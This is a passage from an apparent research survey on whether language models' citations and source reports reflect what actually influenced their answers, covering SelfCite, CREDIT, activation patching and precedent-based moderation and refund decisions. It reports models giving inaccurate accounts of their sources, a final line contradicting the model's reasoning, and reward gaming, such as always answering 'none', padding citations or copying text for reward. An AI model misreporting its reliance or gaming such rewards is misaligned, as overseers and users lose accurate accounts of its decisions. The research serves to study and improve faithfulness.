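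Small oversights can distort this test too. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage about the 2016 Summer Olympics might have had 2029 in its text but 2016 in its title, so a model that read the title would have seemed to answer from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with classifiers that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance. The researchers explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it can't explain their result, because they had removed the original date from every passage. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the date. A good classifier should have caught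 the mismatch, so the result mainly shows that these classifiers are poor at noticing a changed date. However, even a perfect classifier would have accepted the citation in the Berlin example, because the document did support the answer.

### Inside a model that cites

*How Do LLMs Cite?* examines what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. This model had the highest rate of answers from memory in Abbas and colleagues' test. The instructions tell the model to cite the document only if it is relevant. In one example, the document is the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the model answers a question about Uganda's capital, then either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. In a second run, the document is an unrelated sentence of the same form.

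The researchers copied the model's internal activity from one run into the other, one component at a time, a method called activation patching. They measured how far each copy moved the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the bracket leads by 4 points with the relevant document and trails by 4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the second run reduces the deficit to 2 points, the score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25, so that component restores a quarter of the difference.

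The decision to cite begins in the early layers, where the model detects that the document and the question name the same thing. The word "Uganda" in the question is identical in both runs, but copying its internal representation from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting one of them, attention head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60 percent of the citation behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it. Later layers combine these signals and raise the score of the bracket.

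The internal representation of the answer was not among the most important influences on the citation. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may choose its citation by a shortcut parallel to the process that produces the answer. This would fit the Ledger example, where the words planted in a passage about the Joker included the actor's name, although that example comes from a different model.

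They then strengthened or weakened the components they had found:

- Multiplying the output of components that favour citation by 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying the output of components that citation depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.
- On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several documents, multiplying by 1.2 raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

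These results confirm that the components affect whether the model cites. They don't show that strengthening the components makes its citations more faithful, because doing so across the full set of simple questions also slightly increased unwarranted citations. Even after the improvement on HotpotQA, almost 98 percent of the answers lacked the right set of citations.

The evidence for the shortcut is also limited. The irrelevant documents described the same kind of fact about a different subject, so a matching name was enough to distinguish the two runs. A document about Uganda's president would have been a harder test of whether the model checks more than the name. The researchers studied one model and didn't trace how it produces its answers, so they couldn't establish how much the two processes overlap.

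Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found that models keep some record of how they answered. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and a question, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. The researchers then copied the stored internal state for the question and answer between two runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. The report changed to match the copied state in every case they tested.

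This seems more promising than matching names, but Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the record shows that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was present. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models cited it as their source, although they could also answer correctly without it. A refund model that had learned the shop's 30-day limit in training might likewise cite the returns policy whenever the policy was in its input.

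## SelfCite and CREDIT, two ways of training a model to name what it used

SelfCite and CREDIT train models with removal tests, which check whether the output changes when part of the input is removed. Training that instead rewards citing sources that fit the answer may lead a refund model to cite the returns policy whenever it appears in the input. SelfCite teaches a model to cite the sentences its statements depend on. CREDIT teaches a model to report whether a piece of information changed its answer, including when none did.

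### Rewards for sources that look right

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early model trained to give references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to search the web and collect references as it browsed, so that people could check its facts more easily. According to Hecate He (2021), judges looked for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. They preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time.

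*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which writes an answer together with a supporting quote. While quoting, the model can produce only text that appears word for word in a retrieved document. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it, and DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train the model on human preferences.

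Neither method tests whether the model relied on what it cites, so the raters would reward a post-rationalised citation like the one for "Berlin". The more recent *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test this either. It hides a citation in a scientific paper and rewards a model for finding the work that the human author cited. Training raised the model's success rate from 49.4 to 59.8 percent, but the human author's choice of citation doesn't show what a model used.

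### How SelfCite scores a citation

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate the reward from the model's own probabilities. Their model reads a long document with numbered sentences and lists the relevant numbers after each statement it writes. To score a list, they keep the statement fixed and compare its probability under different versions of the document. The score has two parts, which apply the necessity and sufficiency tests to log probabilities:

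- probability drop = log p(statement given the full document) − log p(statement given the document without the cited sentences)
- probability hold = log p(statement given only the cited sentences) − log p(statement given the full document)

Suppose the model gives a statement about the shop's refund rules a probability of 0.6 with the full document, 0.15 with the cited sentences removed, and 0.5 with only those sentences. In natural logarithms, the drop is log(0.6 / 0.15) = 1.386 and the hold is log(0.5 / 0.6) = −0.182, which add up to about 1.20.

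The full document's probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out:

score = log p(statement given only the cited sentences) − log p(statement given everything else)

In the example, this is log(0.5 / 0.15), again about 1.20. The score therefore measures how much better the cited sentences predict the statement than the rest of the document does.

If the model can produce the statement from memory, both probabilities are high and every citation scores close to zero. These low scores make sense, but SelfCite uses them only to rank citations for the same statement, so one citation still comes first even if the differences are tiny. This gives the model little reason to leave out a citation when it didn't need the document. This is an inference from the formula that Chuang and colleagues' main benchmark doesn't test.

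### Turning the scores into training data

For each statement, Chuang and colleagues sample ten lists of sentence numbers and keep the list with the highest score. In one example, the model was summarising a government report on privacy law, and the correct sources were sentences 302, 303 and 306. Its first attempt left out 302, added 305 and scored 0.547. The correct list scored 0.578, and two worse lists scored 0.461 and 0.375.

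To avoid having to select the best-scoring citations for every answer, SelfCite trained the model on citations already selected this way. It used 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. For each pair, it marked the model's original response as rejected and the same response with the best-scoring citations as preferred. Training then made the preferred version more likely relative to the rejected one. Nobody labelled citations for this stage, but the starting model, LongCite-8B, had already learned to cite from about 45,000 examples that other AI systems had annotated.

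The benchmark, LongBench-Cite, combines five collections of long documents. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the cited sentences fully supported each statement and whether they were relevant. F1 combines these judgements into one score out of 100.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations, no training | 77.5 |
| Training on the preferred citations | 77.9 |
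| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

The answers were about as good after training as before, scoring 69.8 compared with 69.6. A commercial tool, Claude Citations, reached an F1 of 81.3 with a model that was probably much larger.

GPT-4o checked only whether the sources backed the statements, so these gains are in support. They show that removal scores help find supporting sentences, but not how much more often the trained model cites what it relied on. A direct test would remove the cited sentences from new documents and compare the effects before and after training.

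The score also has a loophole, because a longer citation often scores higher. In the extreme case, the model cites the whole document, and the score compares the full document with no document. If the statement has a probability of 0.05 without the document, the score is log(0.6 / 0.05), or about 2.48, twice the score of the precise citation.

Chuang and colleagues saw a version of this in training. They had excluded candidates longer than 384 tokens, unless the citation was a single sentence, but the preferred citations were still slightly longer than the rejected ones. The model learned to cite more text. Its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5.

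SelfCite fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions cited the same amount of text. F1 then rose to 71.5. But with 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 dropped back to 64.4.

### How CREDIT labels an answer

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, deal with the case that SelfCite handles poorly, in which the model didn't need the information it was given. Their method, CREDIT, produces its training labels in four steps:

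1. The model receives a question and a piece of information, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably X. It ends its response with a line that names what it relied on, or "none".
2. The researchers put the question to the model four more times without the remark.
3. If the model answered X with the remark but at most once without it, they label the remark influential. If the model gave a different answer, or answered X at least three times without the remark, they label it non-influential. They discard the cases in between.
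4. They rewrite the last line to match the label and leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged.

The model then trains on the corrected responses. If a remark influenced the answer, the new line names the remark and adds, "I would not have given this answer without it." Suppose a supervisor suggests approving the headphone refund, and the model does so. If the model also approves the refund in all four runs without her suggestion, the correct line is "none", even though the model agreed with her.

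The evaluation counts two kinds of error. An omission leaves out influential information, and a false attribution names information that made no difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model names influential information and how often it leaves out information that made no difference. A model that always names the information scores 0.50, as does one that never names it.

The table shows the results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions, each asked with a correct and a wrong suggestion. Arrows point from the result before training to the result after.

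| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven commercial models that had not received this training on a larger set of 1,708 questions. These models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, while the four trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81. Claude Opus 5.5 named only 10 percent of the suggestions that had changed its answer. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of such suggestions, but also 65 percent of those that had made no difference.

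The improvement comes from the labels rather than the new format. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the training examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50. It scored only 0.51 when the instructions explained the rule. Another version learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning and scored 0.74 there, but its final line still scored 0.50, so a user who sees only the answer would have learned nothing from it.

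### When the answer agrees with the suggestion

A much simpler rule, naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, also does well on this test. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the user unless the user influenced it. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the larger set, the rule beats CREDIT, 0.87 to 0.80.

Users can apply that rule themselves, so the model's report is most useful when the answer and the suggestion agree. In those cases the rule scores 0.50 by construction, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 on the trivia questions and from 0.52 to 0.74 on the larger set. This is the best evidence that the trained models report something a user couldn't already see.

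The remaining errors can overstate or understate the influence of a user's suggestion. When asked how many houses a Monopoly set contains, Qwen3-8B answered 32 in all four runs without a suggestion. When a user suggested 32, it wrote that it would not have given this answer without the suggestion. When asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered Bobby Ewing in all four runs without a suggestion. It switched to J.R. Ewing when a user suggested that name, but then reported relying on nothing.

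The reports may also be educated guesses. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's own report raised the score to 0.87. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise questions it is unlikely to answer correctly alone. That would be useful, but it would not give the model access to how it reached a particular answer, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it has such access.

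The model's reasoning sometimes contains a draft of the final line. After training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26 percent of such responses, up from 2 percent. In one, the model credited a hidden tag for the answer in its draft but wrote "none" in the line shown to the user. The draft was right, so an overseer who can read the reasoning should check it as well.

### Information that the training left out

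CREDIT's training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Zhou and colleagues then tested three kinds of information that the training had left out. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training.

| Information | In training? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | yes | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.86 |
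| Another AI's answer | yes | 0.56 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.87 |
| Tag labelled as a verified answer | no | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| User who claims to be a professor | no | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| Note in the system prompt | no | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.58 |

The improvement carried over to the tags and the claims of expertise, but it depended partly on their wording. When the researchers rephrased them, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.04 on tags and 0.08 on claims of expertise.

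It hardly carried over to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In one test, a neutral note in the system prompt stated the answer, and Qwen3-8B almost always followed it. After training, the model acknowledged the note in only 2 percent of the cases where the note had influenced its answer. A shop that puts its refund rules in the system prompt might therefore get reports of "none" for decisions those rules determined. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used trivia questions.

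The training had to cover several kinds of information. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score for reporting tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

The results for longer passages are more relevant to retrieved documents. FaithEval pairs science questions with passages that a language model wrote to argue for a false answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98 percent of cases where it was influential and 65 percent of cases where it wasn't. Across three training runs, the first figure fell to between 86 and 92 percent, and the second to between 21 and 38 percent.

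Reports were less accurate when two sources gave conflicting answers. Training raised the scores of the three models in the table from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. When the influential source was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8 to 9 percent of the time.

All of these tests used questions with one short answer. A refund decision with several reasons would be harder to label, because someone would first have to work out which part of the decision each source supports.

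### Duplicate sources and the cost of testing

Both methods can miss reliance when sources repeat each other, but in different ways. CREDIT labels sources by removing one at a time, so it has the same problem that arose with the three identical headphone refunds. If the shop's model approves a refund only because of two identical precedents, the correct line under CREDIT's definition would be "none". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detecting sources that matter only jointly requires testing combinations. Their experiments with several sources used conflicting answers, so the refund example is an inference from the definition.

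SelfCite removes all the cited sentences together. If two sentences contain the same fact and the model cites only one, the probability might stay at 0.5 after the removal because the other sentence remains, for a score of log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. If it cites both, the probability might fall to 0.15, for a score of log(0.5 / 0.15) = 1.20. Citing every copy therefore scores higher, if one of the ten candidates includes them all. Like Yuan and colleagues' test of hiding every copy, the score cannot show which copy the model used.

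Testing combinations of passages quickly increases the number of reruns. With four reruns per test, checking five passages one at a time takes 20 extra answers, and checking every combination takes 124. CREDIT does its reruns before training, and the trained model then reports its sources without any. A version with one rerun per question scored 0.83, not clearly worse than the 0.86 with four.

SelfCite saves computation in a similar way, because the trained model writes its citations as part of the answer. ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's contribution by removing random sets of sentences, needs between 32 and 256 extra runs of the model. An operator can still rerun a sample of decisions as an audit, and Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks where the stakes are high. They warn that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

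### Citation rewards in reinforcement learning

CREDIT trains on corrected examples, and SelfCite on pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning gives a model more freedom to find ways of earning a reward. A variant of CREDIT showed this by giving the model a point whenever its report matched the measured influence of the suggestion. Suggestions made no difference in about 79 percent of the model's attempts, so it could earn most of the points by always reporting "none". It could also earn the point by ignoring the suggestion, which made "none" correct. Its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. This variant left out parts of the method it was based on, including a balanced set of examples, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't work here.

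*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a citation reward still helped late in training. DR Tulu is a model with 8 billion weights that searches for information and writes long reports. Its main reward comes from lists of criteria that another language model writes and updates during training. An additional reward depends on whether the cited sources exist, are relevant and support each claim, but it does not measure whether the model relied on them.

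At step 650, Shao and colleagues split the training into two runs and turned off the citation reward in one. At step 1,300, the average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the benchmark that also grades citations, the scores were 86.4 and 86.7. The model apparently no longer needed the citation reward to keep its performance. But both runs had used the reward for the first 650 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model could have learned to cite well without it. The 0.6-point difference is also weak evidence that the reward did harm, because there was only one run of each kind.

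Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of how a model can exploit such a reward. A model can raise its citation precision by repeating retrieved text word for word, because the source always supports a sentence copied from it. Their updated criteria can penalise copying when it appears.

SelfCite's published training doesn't directly reward copying, because the preferred and rejected responses contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. If reinforcement learning also rewarded the statements, copying could score highly. A distinctive copied sentence might have a probability of 0.9 when the original is in the input and 0.001 when it isn't, for a score of log(900), or about 6.8, compared with 1.20 for the careful paraphrase in the earlier example. Chuang and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning but did not try it, so this risk is untested.

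A removal test would correctly find that a copied sentence depends strongly on its source, but the source may have affected only the wording. For example, a refund model could decide on price alone and then copy a line from the returns policy into its letter. SelfCite's score for that line would be high even if removing the policy left the decision unchanged. To find out whether the policy affected the decision, the shop would have to score the decision separately from the sentence that explains it.

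## Past decisions retrieved as precedents in moderation and refund requests

A precedent shows a refund model what someone decided in a past case, which the rule in a returns policy does not. The recorded decision matters most for borderline requests, where the rule leaves room for judgement. Researchers can test the decision's effect directly by changing it from "deny" to "approve" and leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

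### A repository of judged cases

Developers often guide AI models with written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model learns to follow a list of them. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed supplementing such principles with a collection of judged cases.

Their process starts with a real question, such as one from the owner of a free mobile game who wants a legal strategy. The owner has millions of American players, sells user data and runs ads. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts should affect how an AI answers questions like this. For the game, these facts included whether minors play it and whether the advertisers also collect data. A language model then writes variations on the question. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with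 the game company.

Members of the public would then judge which kind of answer, such as a refusal, general advice or a follow-up question, suits each version. Feng and colleagues had not yet carried out this step. The judgements would stay in a database instead of in a model's weights, so a community could use them with any model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this approach to judges' use of precedent. The main argument for the approach is that it makes models more predictable. A model told to be fair relies on what "fair" meant in its training text, and its developers can't easily foresee how it will apply the word to a new situation. A set of fair decisions makes the meaning more specific. People may also agree on cases more easily than on principles. For instance, they might all want an online service to treat children differently from adults but disagree about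 why.

Caputo also raises several objections. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, and a collection of cases doesn't settle which of these matter. In Feng and colleagues' process, experts make that choice, which leaves out everyone else's views. It is also still hard to predict how a model will extend the pattern in past cases to a new one, and nobody could write enough cases to cover every situation.

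Caputo's solution is to combine cases with principles. The public would choose the principles, and a language model would write cases that test their limits. People would then judge the cases, explain their judgements and discuss which similarities should count. When Caputo drafted the essay in 2024, nobody had used the case-based approach to train a language model, so the claim about predictability was still theoretical.

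### Marking each case before deciding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned the use of precedents into a procedure and tested it with both people and language models. It has three steps:

1. A search step finds the past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case. In the main tests, it found 15.
2. A person or a language model marks each one "Precedent" if it supports the same decision in the new case, or "Doesn't Apply" if an important fact differs.
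3. The system derives the final decision from the cases marked as precedents.

In the headphone example, the five nearest requests were three approvals (A, B and D) and two refusals (C and E). If the supervisor finds that the customers in A and D had extended warranties, she marks those two cases as inapplicable. That leaves one approval and two refusals, so the shop refuses the request. A colleague who disagrees can see which cases she ruled out.

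The final decision depends on the marked cases by construction, as it did with the voting classifier. It is harder to tell why a language model marked a case as it did. The model sees the past decision along with the facts, so it could choose an outcome first and then mark the cases that agree with it. Such post-rationalisation would not show up in the accuracy figures.

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were, and the correct answers came from two groups of earlier raters. Both groups had seen toxic content online, and one had also been targeted by it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with written rules.

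| Community or group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic content | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The exception was AmItheAsshole, where users ask others to judge their behaviour. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which would leave less for precedents to clarify.

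The gains also depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the cases, the human participants made a final decision that didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. In AmItheAsshole, where binding precedents had not helped, the free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than the rule-based ones.

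For most groups, then, reading similar cases did not help much unless the decision had to follow them. Chen and Zhang could not test free decisions with the language model because the full set of cases didn't fit into its input. A refund model that reads a few precedents but doesn't have to follow them is making free decisions, so it may not achieve the gains in the table.

Accuracy was less reliable when the search found only one or three cases. With so few, sometimes none had the right decision, so even perfect marking would have failed. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably at three to ten or more cases, depending on the group.

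These tests measure accuracy as agreement with what moderators or raters had decided, and the procedure treats past decisions as correct. The results therefore show that precedents help a new decision-maker reproduce a community's judgements, good or bad. If a record is wrong and the decision-maker marks it as a precedent, the error counts towards the final decision.

### Precedents for filtering images

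Precedents can also help a model identify the relevant rule. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, used them in guardrails, which are filters that block content an operator forbids. Their tests covered 11 policies on subjects such as violence, spam and deception, with 16 labelled example images for each.

To build the archive, a model that handles images and text captions each example image, decides whether it breaks a policy, and gives a reason. If the decision matches the human label, the system stores the image, caption, decision, reason and policy as a precedent. If it doesn't, the model criticises its caption, rewrites it and tries again. For a new image, the system looks up the most similar precedents and adds their policies and reasons to the model's input.

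The alternative was to put all 11 policies in the input. The table compares the two approaches by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The last two columns come from an easier test in which the model considered only one policy at a time.

| Model | 11 policies, no precedents | 11 policies, precedents | One policy, no precedents | One policy, precedents |
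|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.584 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.771 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.569 | 0.691 | not reported | not reported |
| LLaVA | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.654 |

Precedents helped all three models, but less when there was only one policy to consider. GPT-4o's gain fell from 0.142 to 0.059, and LLaVA's from 0.061 to 0.015, so much of the benefit seems to come from helping the model find the right policy.

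The method also adapted better to new policies. Yang and colleagues held out each of eleven policies in turn, training a version of LLaVA on the other ten and giving it 16 examples of the held-out one. F1 averaged 0.659, compared with 0.492 for LlavaGuard, a similar model trained on fixed policies. The new model caught more violations (65 percent, compared with 36 percent for LlavaGuard), but more of the images it flagged were harmless (33 percent, compared with 22 percent).

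A model wrote the reasons that reviewers will find in these precedents. Yang and colleagues had the model explain its own prediction because it made up more when justifying a label they gave it. They kept only the explanations that led to the correct label. This check can't catch a correct decision made for a bad reason, and that reason would carry over to later decisions that use the precedent.

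### Analogies without a record

A model can also learn to write its own precedents. In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) trained a model to moderate online posts. The model states a rule, describes a similar case, explains its reasoning and then labels the post.

The training starts with real decisions. For each post, a search finds similar labeled posts, and the model learns to write explanations that draw on them. The trained model then invents similar cases on its own, and a second model derives a rule from them. Finally, the first model trains again on explanations that contain the rule and the invented cases.

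The finished model had an average F1 of 89.2 out of 100. A version whose rules came from single posts scored 84.7, and one that retrieved stored examples and derived a rule in separate steps scored 86.9. Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules and preferred those based on analogies to those based on a single post in 85 percent of cases.

Mou and Wu write that their design makes each decision traceable to rules and analogical evidence, but the finished model writes the analogies itself. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026), which describes a closely related system, states that the trained model needs no database and generates its own reference cases. In one case, CHAIRO's model flags a remark about students with low exam scores by comparing it to the claim that a "low score equals low ability". A reader cannot look up who judged that claim, or whether anyone did. A refund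 model trained this way might justify an approval by describing an earlier one that never happened.

On the same posts, CARO scored 89.2, while Class-RAG, which retrieves stored examples, scored 75.5. An operator may therefore have to choose between accuracy and citations that people can check.

The invented cases may still reflect something the model learned. When Mou and Wu used random posts instead of similar ones in the first stage of training, F1 fell by 2.3 points. This shows that the choice of training examples matters, but not that a particular analogy affected a particular label. CARO's last training stage trains the model to prefer explanations written with access to real precedents. This raised the share of answers containing an analogy from 93.5 to 99.3 percent, but F1 only from 88.8 to 89.2. Wu and colleagues say the stage is meant to make the reasoning more explicit and consistent,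 not to improve accuracy.

### Changing only the recorded decision

When a model reads real precedents, their facts and their recorded decisions may affect it differently. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told it to decide by applying the policy to the facts of the request.

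The researchers' main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies, which they paraphrased from the public policies of companies such as Airbnb and Best Buy and of the US tax authority. All 65 requests were borderline. In four attempts without precedents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model, approved each request at least once and denied it at least once. For each request, one of the researchers wrote six precedents, three that would be approved under the policy and three that would be denied. Each precedent was a near-copy of the request with one to five details changed.

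One refund request concerned Steam, an online shop for computer games. A customer had bought a game 9 days earlier and played it for 3 hours before an update removed an advertised online multiplayer feature. Steam's policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the game has been played for less than 2 hours, and leaves other requests to staff discretion. The three precedents described the same complaint, but each had a serious obstacle to a refund. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had been banned from the game, and the third had bought it 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours.

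DeepSeek decided the request six times under each condition.

| Precedents shown | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The three cases, recorded as DENY | 0 |
| The same cases, recorded as APPROVE | 6 |
| The same cases, no decision recorded | 0 |

In one of the approvals, DeepSeek justified its decision by pointing to "similar past cases". Yao and colleagues include this reason as an illustration from a single sampled decision, so it doesn't show how often models cite precedents this way.

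The same pattern appeared across the full set of requests. The label effect is the percentage-point change in the approval rate when the recorded decisions change from DENY to APPROVE.

| Policies | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine public policies | 41.7 | 32.7 | not tested |
| Six invented policies | 53.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 |

In a separate comparison, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Reasoning also lowered the model's approval rate without precedents from 54.4 to 25.0 percent, so some of the reduction in the effect may have come from the lower starting point.

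### Approvable facts and fewer approvals

A precedent's facts had the opposite effect. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rate on the 65 requests, in percent, for each combination of facts and recorded decisions. Without precedents, the rate was 55.1 percent.

| Recorded decision | Precedents the policy would approve | Precedents the policy would deny |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None | 33.1 | 59.2 |
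| DENY | 5.6 | 28.7 |

In the middle row, where the model saw only facts, approvable precedents led to an approval rate 26.2 points lower than deniable ones did (the rounded figures differ by 26.1). For Luna, the difference was 21.0 points.

A likely reason is that the request looks weaker next to stronger ones. If three earlier customers played for less than 2 hours, 3 hours looks long. Yao and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation. The model may use the precedents to work out what the request lacks, even if the policy doesn't require it, or good precedents may raise the standard regardless of what the request lacks. Their experiments could not distinguish between the two.

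The model might also have been right to become stricter, if the comparison revealed real flaws in the request. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and agreed on an answer for each. They approved 19, denied 20, and found too little information in one. If the precedents were revealing real flaws, they should have reduced approvals mainly among the requests people denied. Instead, approvable facts lowered approval by 24.6 points among requests people approved and by 23.3 points among those they denied. The samples were too small to rule out a fairly large difference between the two groups, but the facts clearly pushed some decisions away from the human answer.

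In this experiment, three correctly recorded approvals lowered the approval rate from 55.1 to 44.1 percent, which complicates the claim that examples make a model more predictable. A shop that fills its archive with approved requests to make its model more generous might therefore get fewer approvals. Caputo's question about which similarities will count matters in practice because the model may focus on the differences between cases.

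The facts of three correctly recorded approvals lowered the approval rate from 55.1% to 33.1%, and adding the recorded decisions raised it to 44.1%. The usual necessity test for reliance removes the whole precedent, which would raise the rate by 11 points and suggest that the precedents counted against the customer, even though the recorded approvals helped. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing only the recorded decision.

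### Near-copies, related cases and clear cases

The label effect was much smaller when the precedents were not near-copies of the request. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues gave each request either its own near-copies or the near-copies written for another request under the same policy. The table shows both effects for DeepSeek in percentage points.

| Precedents | Effect of recorded decisions | Effect of facts |
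|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | 42.7 | −29.0 |
| Near-copies of another request | 9.0 | −22.3 |

The label effect fell from about 43 points to 9, with an uncertainty range that reached down to zero, while the facts kept most of their influence. On the invented policies, a different set of related cases, which were clearly approvable or deniable, gave a label effect of 15 to 23 points. The size of the label effect therefore depends on which related cases the search finds.

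In a shop's real archive, some precedents would probably match a new request much more closely than others. Many customers return the same headphones for the same fault, so their requests could be near-copies, while an unusual complaint would bring up only loosely related cases. Yao and colleagues did not test precedents from a real stream of requests.

Recorded decisions also had little effect on requests that were not borderline for DeepSeek. Changing the records for 72 such requests moved approval by 4.0 points, narrowly missing the study's criterion for a reliable effect. But these precedents came from other requests and had only a small effect on borderline requests too, so the test doesn't show how near-copies of the request would affect a clear case.

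Luna's results suggest that near-copies can change decisions a model would otherwise make consistently. Without precedents, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries for 45 of the 65 requests. Changing the recorded decisions on near-copies still moved its approval rate on those 45 requests by 27.2 points.

Precedents may be more helpful when a request has a definite answer. In a test with 24 invented cases, DeepSeek had to do one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. It was right 79.9 percent of the time without precedents, 93.8 percent with correctly recorded ones and 81.2 percent with wrongly recorded ones. The difference between correct and wrong records was too uncertain to establish an effect.

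### Truthful citations of false records

In the Steam example, a model that cites the approved precedents accurately reports what influenced it, so the citation is faithful by the causal test. The recorded decisions were the only thing that changed, and approvals rose from none to all six. But the policy did not support approving those earlier requests, so they were bad grounds for approving this one.

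The refund might still be reasonable, since the policy allows discretion and the customer had lost an advertised feature. But the model would not have approved it consistently without the false records, and it might use the same records to approve a much weaker request.

Training a model to report its sources honestly would not solve this problem. A model trained with CREDIT should name the precedents that changed its answer, and in this case its report would be accurate. The report would help the supervisor if she opened the cases, because an approval for a banned player is easy to question. If she saw only that the model had followed three precedents, the decision would look consistent with past practice.

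Chen and Zhang's marking step might catch such a record. A person who compared the facts would probably mark all three Steam cases as not applying. A model might do the same, unless the word "APPROVE" also affected how it marked them. If the step missed the false records, binding precedents would make the damage worse, because the final decision would have to follow them.

### Re-deciding stored cases

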